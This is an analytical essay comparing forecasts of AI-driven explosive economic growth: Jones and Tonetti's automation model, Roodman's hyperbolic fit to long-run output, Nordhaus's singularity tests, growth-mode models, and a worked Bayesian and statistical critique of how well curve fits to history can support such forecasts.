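- AI could change the idea production function itself. Helping scientists find and combine earlier work would raise φ, and helping them choose experiments would raise λ.
- The supply of AI workers could grow much faster than the human workforce.
- People and AI may do a task together, so better AI would make people more productive at the tasks that remain.

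Adding AI workers would change the model less than it seems. Machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do, so an AI worker is another kind of machine. It would raise growth quickly only if it could do tasks that existing machines cannot, or if the economy could produce it faster than other capital. Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

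Coey's point about φ could matter more. With the other numbers unchanged, raising φ from −2 to −1 would increase r from one-third to one-half and Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4. No one knows how soon AI might change φ, and Coey calls his evidence so far anecdotal.

Focusing on the speed of automation, the blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. It argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned on one task to others. The data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect. The blog also argues that a low elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, although energy and other physical limits could still slow growth.

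Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of this work that growth requires. People still did 19% of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, around twenty times the historical rate.

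That forecast depends mainly on robots. Its author cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and claims that the same progress will extend to physical work. Fast progress on computer tasks is weak evidence for this, especially if Moravec's paradox holds. He also expects that Jones's model would produce his growth forecast under his assumptions, but he did not run the model.

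In the interview *Our AI Future* (Stanford GSB, 2026), Jones says that AI able to do everything the best software engineers do on a computer is either already here or less than five years away. But he argues that capable technology takes a long time to change an economy. Self-driving cars were still spreading slowly more than twenty years after a well-known robot race in 2005. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because the job involves more than reading scans.

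These examples support the weak-links view, but they come from single-purpose systems, and the critics think AI has overcome that limitation. The simulation based on the computer industry partly addresses the critics' objections by dropping the assumption that machines will improve at the average past rate, but it still assumes a single kind of idea and a low σ. Korinek and colleagues go further by letting the user choose how fast AI spreads, but they acknowledge that their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably too low because it leaves out some feedback between research and automation.

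### Nordhaus's signs of a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed using economic statistics, rather than forecasts of AI, to check whether a growth explosion is approaching. He reasoned that if information can easily replace other inputs, then cheaper computing should shift spending towards information technology, raise capital's share of income, and speed up productivity growth long before growth explodes. Capital's share had been rising, but productivity growth had not sped up, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

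Jones and Tonetti's data, collected for another purpose, provide more recent figures for two of these signs. Capital's share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as Nordhaus's hypothesis predicts, but the share going to computers has fallen since 2000, contrary to its prediction.

Their simulations also suggest that a steady capital share would not rule out much faster growth later. In the baseline, capital's share stays between about 36% and 38% while growth gradually accelerates. Nordhaus was testing for a singularity caused by easy substitution between inputs, whereas growth in this model accelerates because machines take over more tasks, even though substitution between tasks remains hard.

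### Why the two approaches disagree

Roodman's hyperbola and Jones and Tonetti's model both include feedback from output to ideas and back to output, but the feedback is much stronger in Roodman's. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, total output grows about sixfold between 2020 and 2075 as its growth rate rises from 3.0% to 3.5%, which corresponds to a B of roughly 0.1. With Roodman's B of 0.55, the same increase in output would raise growth from 3% to about 8%.

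Each approach fits its own data, but the data come from different kinds of economy. Roodman's data cover twelve thousand years, most of them Malthusian, when births rose with output. Jones and Tonetti's data start in 1950, when births no longer followed output. In their model, population grows by 1% a year regardless of the economy, and every task that people still do slows overall growth.

Neither model's match with history is a strong test of its forecast, because the parameters were chosen to fit historical data. Roodman chose his to fit the long acceleration. Jones and Tonetti set research productivity so that their slower simulation starts near the actual growth rate, and they chose how hard each task is to automate so that capital's share is about right in four of the years between 1950 and 2023.

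The forecasts would differ less if AI quickly took over the remaining human tasks, because growth in Jones and Tonetti's model becomes explosive once machines do every task, even with the low elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) that they use.

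## What a good fit to history can and cannot show

A forecast of explosive growth from AI that draws on history depends on three claims: the fitted curve describes past growth, feedback between people and ideas produced that growth, and the same feedback will work when AI systems do the research. A close fit supports only the first claim, and only if the data are accurate and the curve has been compared with rival curves.

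Evidence about the cause has to come from cases where population varied independently of other influences, such as Kremer's regions cut off by rising seas. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel adds that a test of Kremer's theory should rely almost entirely on preindustrial data, because rival theories also explain the later acceleration. Someone who only wants to extend the trend should use all the data. Roodman replied that the two tasks overlap, and that modern data matter too because the theory was first developed to explain modern growth.

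Garfinkel also imagines a planet large enough to support today's population as hunter-gatherers with the technology of 10,000 BCE. If people find the easy ideas first, a general version of Kremer's model predicts that this world would soon grow much faster than ours, since it has as many inventors and more easy ideas left. He admits that the example stretches the theory unfairly. But fitting a curve to world output could not reveal such a problem, because population and technology rose together in the historical record.

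The claim about AI needs evidence from the present. In a comment under the Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander doubts that AI tools for researchers are enough to restore hyperbolic growth, which requires that additional spending keep speeding up research. If one AI system doubles a scientist's progress but a second adds nothing, growth gets only a single boost.

Some of these claims can also be wrong while others are right. A poor fit to the historical data would not refute Karnofsky's theoretical case for AI-driven growth, and the curve and its explanation could both be correct for past farming economies but not for an economy driven by AI.

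### Why the line looks so straight

An invented economy shows that a straight-line fit proves little. The economy starts at size 1 in year 0 and grows at continuously compounded rates of 0.1% a year until 1600, 0.6% until 1900 and 3% after that. These rates don't depend on its size. The last column of the table comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of size against the logarithm of the years left until a chosen singularity date of 2050.

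| Year | Years before 2050 | Size of the economy | Size on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,050 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1000 | 1,050 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 1500 | 550 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 1700 | 350 | 9.0 | 13 |
| 1800 | 250 | 16 | 23 |
| 1900 | 150 | 30 | 56 |
| 1950 | 100 | 134 | 113 |
| 2000 | 50 | 602 | 370 |
| 2020 | 30 | 1,097 | 890 |

The line explains 97% of the variation in the logarithm of size, compared with 61% when the horizontal axis shows calendar years. Its slope implies a scale effect, B, of 0.58, close to Roodman's 0.55 for the real world, even though this economy has no feedback. The line's value for 1900 is almost twice the true size, but this error looks small on an axis covering a thousandfold range.

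Most of the straightening comes from the horizontal axis, which gives the 70 years after 1950 as much width as the first 1,435 years of the series. Changing the date has little effect on the figure, which rises to 98% for 2030 or 2040 and falls to 93% for 2100. The forecasts are still badly wrong. The line fitted using 2050 puts the economy at about 19,000 in 2045, while another 25 years of 3% growth would bring it to 2,300.

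Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had the same difficulty with real data. Curves with singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration in population. The later dates fit recent figures better and early figures worse. When they estimated the date by computer instead, many solutions fit almost equally well, and the best simple curve put the singularity in 2078.

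Their published date of 2052, plus or minus ten years, comes from a curve with seven adjustable parameters that includes oscillations that speed up towards the singularity. They got the range by refitting the curve after adding or removing a few data points. The range therefore reflects sensitivity to those points but not uncertainty about the curve's shape.

AI Impacts avoids choosing a date by plotting doubling times against the size of the economy. On that graph, the invented economy would appear as three flat steps, at 693, 116 and 23 years. Steps in real data would be harder to see because errors in the early estimates distort the doubling times. Alexander counted back from 2020 and called that date arbitrary. He also warned that he saw the industrial revolution as part of the old trend only by eyeballing heavily transformed graphs and dismissing many outliers.

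Adding data points does not necessarily add information. Three growth rates and two dates of change fully determine the invented economy, so two hundred observations of it would contain little more information than nine, but an ordinary regression would give much smaller standard errors. The real series has a similar problem because, as Johansen and Sornette acknowledge, the population totals for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical smoothing.

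A common rule of thumb for the size of the problem is

independent observations ≈ n × (1 − c) / (1 + c)

where n is the number of observations and c is the correlation between each error and the next. With a correlation of 0.5, 35 observations are worth about 12 independent ones, and with 0.8 they are worth about 4. Roodman's preferred fit has 35 observations and fails his test for independence.

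### How the record since 1960 changes the odds

Suppose someone starts out thinking that two models are equally likely. One is a hyperbola with Roodman's B of 0.55. The other is a growth-mode model in which industry had fully replaced farming by 1960 and grows at a constant rate. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new data:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under one model / probability under the other)

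If both models give the record up to 1960 about the same probability, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and even odds between them stay about even, however closely either one fits the data on a graph.

The probability in this formula is an average over all parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand, so it is lower than the probability at the best fit. If a model fits the data well at only a tenth of an extra parameter's plausible values and fails at the rest, its average is about a tenth of its best result. This is why Christiano, in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, wants to penalise a model with three separate exponentials. Another participant replied that experience with similar systems could easily outweigh the penalty.

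The record since 1960 does separate the two models. On Roodman's curve, average growth rises by 3.8 percentage points between the 1960s and the 2010s, from 2.2% to 6.0%. The growth-mode model predicts no change. Actual growth fell by 1.4 points, so the hyperbola misses by 5.2 points and the growth-mode model by 1.4. If chance errors in this change follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of d points, the evidence favours growth modes by a factor of

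exp[(5.2² − 1.4²) / (2d²)]

| Standard deviation, d | Evidence for growth modes | Remaining chance of the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 280,000 to 1 | below 0.001% |
| 2 points | 23 to 1 | 4% |
| 4 points | 2.2 to 1 | 31% |

Roodman's model implies a d of about 4 because it allows for very large shocks. The decade averages since 1950 suggest a value nearer 1. The result therefore depends mainly on the size of the shocks the models allow for. It also depends on which growth-mode model is used for comparison, since Hanson's preferred version has growth rising throughout this period and would lose support as well.

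The probability of explosive growth depends on what each model implies as well as on the odds between the models. Suppose the chance of explosive growth this century is 90% under the hyperbola and 20% under growth modes. Even odds between the models give 55%. After the evidence since 1960, that falls to 42% if d is 4 and 23% if d is 2. Further evidence for growth modes cannot lower it below the assumed 20%, and two past transitions are a weak basis for that number. Roodman notes that growth modes could also lead to a singularity. If output comes to double every few days or weeks, as Hanson projects for the next mode, the mode after that could follow within days and double output in seconds.

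In a third model, population drove the acceleration until births stopped following output. This model fits the long acceleration about as well as the hyperbola, and it also predicts roughly steady growth since 1960. If all three models start out equally likely and d is 2, the hyperbola ends up with a probability of 2% and the other two with 49% each. We cannot tell those two apart from the output record, but the difference matters for AI because only the population model gives a reason to think that a new supply of researchers would restart the acceleration.

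### The case for an outside view

Roodman presents his fit as an outside view, a forecast based on how often something has happened before. An inside view starts from the details of the present case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that people forecast more accurately when they add an outside view to their inside one. Roodman's inside view is that slowing population growth and the end of catch-up will bring world growth down to 2.5% a year or less.

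The strongest argument for looking further back is that constant growth is a recent pattern that needs explaining. It has lasted about two centuries and describes income per person in a few leading economies. World growth is now more than a hundred times as fast as it was ten thousand years ago, and anyone in 1700 who expected the growth rate of the previous few centuries to last would soon have been wrong. Standard models also give little reason to treat constant growth as natural, since they produce it only by assuming it.

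One can accept this argument without being confident in the hyperbola. Christiano's conclusion from history is "maybe, maybe not", which he considers a large change from assuming the future will resemble the recent past. He then looks at what is happening in technology. Roodman likewise thinks forecasters who expect stagnation should give the hyperbola a little weight. In the example above, a weight of 5% would add 4.5 percentage points to the chance of explosive growth this century, a small increase that still matters for such a large event.

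Getting a more precise base rate from history is difficult. Roodman counts at least two marked accelerations in the last 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two accelerations in the roughly 12,000 years of his preferred series is a rate of about 1.7% per century. But output doubled between 15 and 16 times over that period, which is about one acceleration for every eight doublings. At 3% growth, output would double more than four times in the next century, which implies a chance of about 42% of another acceleration. Both figures come from the same two events, so choosing between them requires a theory of whether accelerations depend on time or on the amount of growth.

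There is also no single outside view. Roodman remarks that growth modes and the growth of bacterial colonies would count as outside views too, and bacteria in a dish stop multiplying when their food runs out. Garfinkel suspects that hyperbolas usually forecast badly, because a hyperbola is often the simplest acceptable fit for anything whose growth has recently jumped, and he thinks the usual cause of such a jump is a one-off change. He offers no count of such cases, so this is a judgement.

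### Farmers, data centres and the date of automation

The most serious objection to using the fits for AI is that B can change. It depends on how quickly new people or machines appear, how much production relies on inputs that cannot increase, and the returns to research. A fit to world output estimates only their combined effect. For most of the record, the growing input was people, the fixed input was land, and much of the research was farmers trying things out.

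In an economy of data centres, investors would decide how fast the workforce grew, and energy or the remaining human jobs might be the scarce input. Even with identical returns to research and fixed inputs, B is much lower when investors have to build machines out of each year's output than when population adjusts instantly. So we could know the historical B exactly and still not know the future one.

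The fitted curve also doesn't estimate when automation will happen. Roodman's median singularity year of 2047 comes from the level of output in 2019, and his equation would give the same year for that output even if nobody had invented computers. If the feedback restarts because of AI, the forecast needs a separate estimate of when AI will be able to do the work.

If the historical B of 0.55 applied after automation, growth would still take about 55 years to rise from 3% to 30%. Full automation in 2035 would then lead to explosive growth around 2090, and full automation in 2060 would lead to it around 2115. A sudden jump in growth when AI arrived would shorten the wait, and essential jobs that still needed people could lengthen it, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, but the historical fit cannot show which would happen.

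### What the infinity means

Robert Solow joked about the difference between a quantity that eventually exceeds any limit and one that does so "before Christmas". Johansen and Sornette think that a singularity marks a change of regime, much as water changes when it boils. In one of their examples, the growth rate becomes infinite while the population stays finite.

Johansen and Sornette (2001) compare the slowdown in population growth to a spinning coin settling on a table. In the ideal equations, the coin completes infinitely many rotations in a finite time, but friction stops a real coin just before that time. Population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before their singularity date, and they take this as a sign that the transition had already begun.

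Roodman gives more specific reasons for the equation to fail, naming three things it neglects. One is that real change happens in steps, which rules out infinite output but not enormous growth. Continuous equations may work well enough when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour. His simulations never reach infinity because the computer stops when the numbers get too large.

The illustrative economy in Roodman's paper also leaves out people's choices about how to use output. It always invests 25% of output in capital, 20% in sustaining the population, 4% in skills and 2.5% in technology, apart from small adjustments as technology improves. Fixed shares do little harm when an economy is settling into steady growth, but they are much less believable when output is multiplying within a few years, because people would probably change how much they consume and invest.

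The third is energy and natural resources. In standard models, production uses inputs without wearing them out any faster, which is physically almost impossible. In Roodman's simulation of an economy that uses up its natural resources, the stock changes by this rule:

yearly change in resources = 0.001 × resources − 0.01 × output

Resources renew by 0.1% a year, and each unit of output destroys a hundredth of a unit of resources. While output is small, resources accumulate, which makes the explosion happen about a thousand years earlier. Once output exceeds a tenth of the resource stock, the economy destroys resources faster than they renew. Output is accelerating by then, so output and resources both soon collapse.

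The collapse depends on people carrying on exactly as before. In reality they might switch to cleaner energy or protect what was left, and Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic. The scenario still shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting endless growth, so the simplest version's prediction of infinity is a poor reason to reject every model of this kind.

Roodman's main lesson is that the system is unstable. He ran the version without depletion twice, setting initial technology, capital and skills each to 0.03117 in the first run and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy exploded around 1800, while the second stayed in a poverty trap. A single history that ended in rapid growth is therefore weak evidence that rapid growth was inevitable.

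Physical limits are better evidence about how long explosive growth could last than about whether it will begin. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes Hanson on a hypothetical growth mode that doubles output every two years for twenty doublings, more than any mode so far. Output would grow about a millionfold, but the mode would last only forty years.
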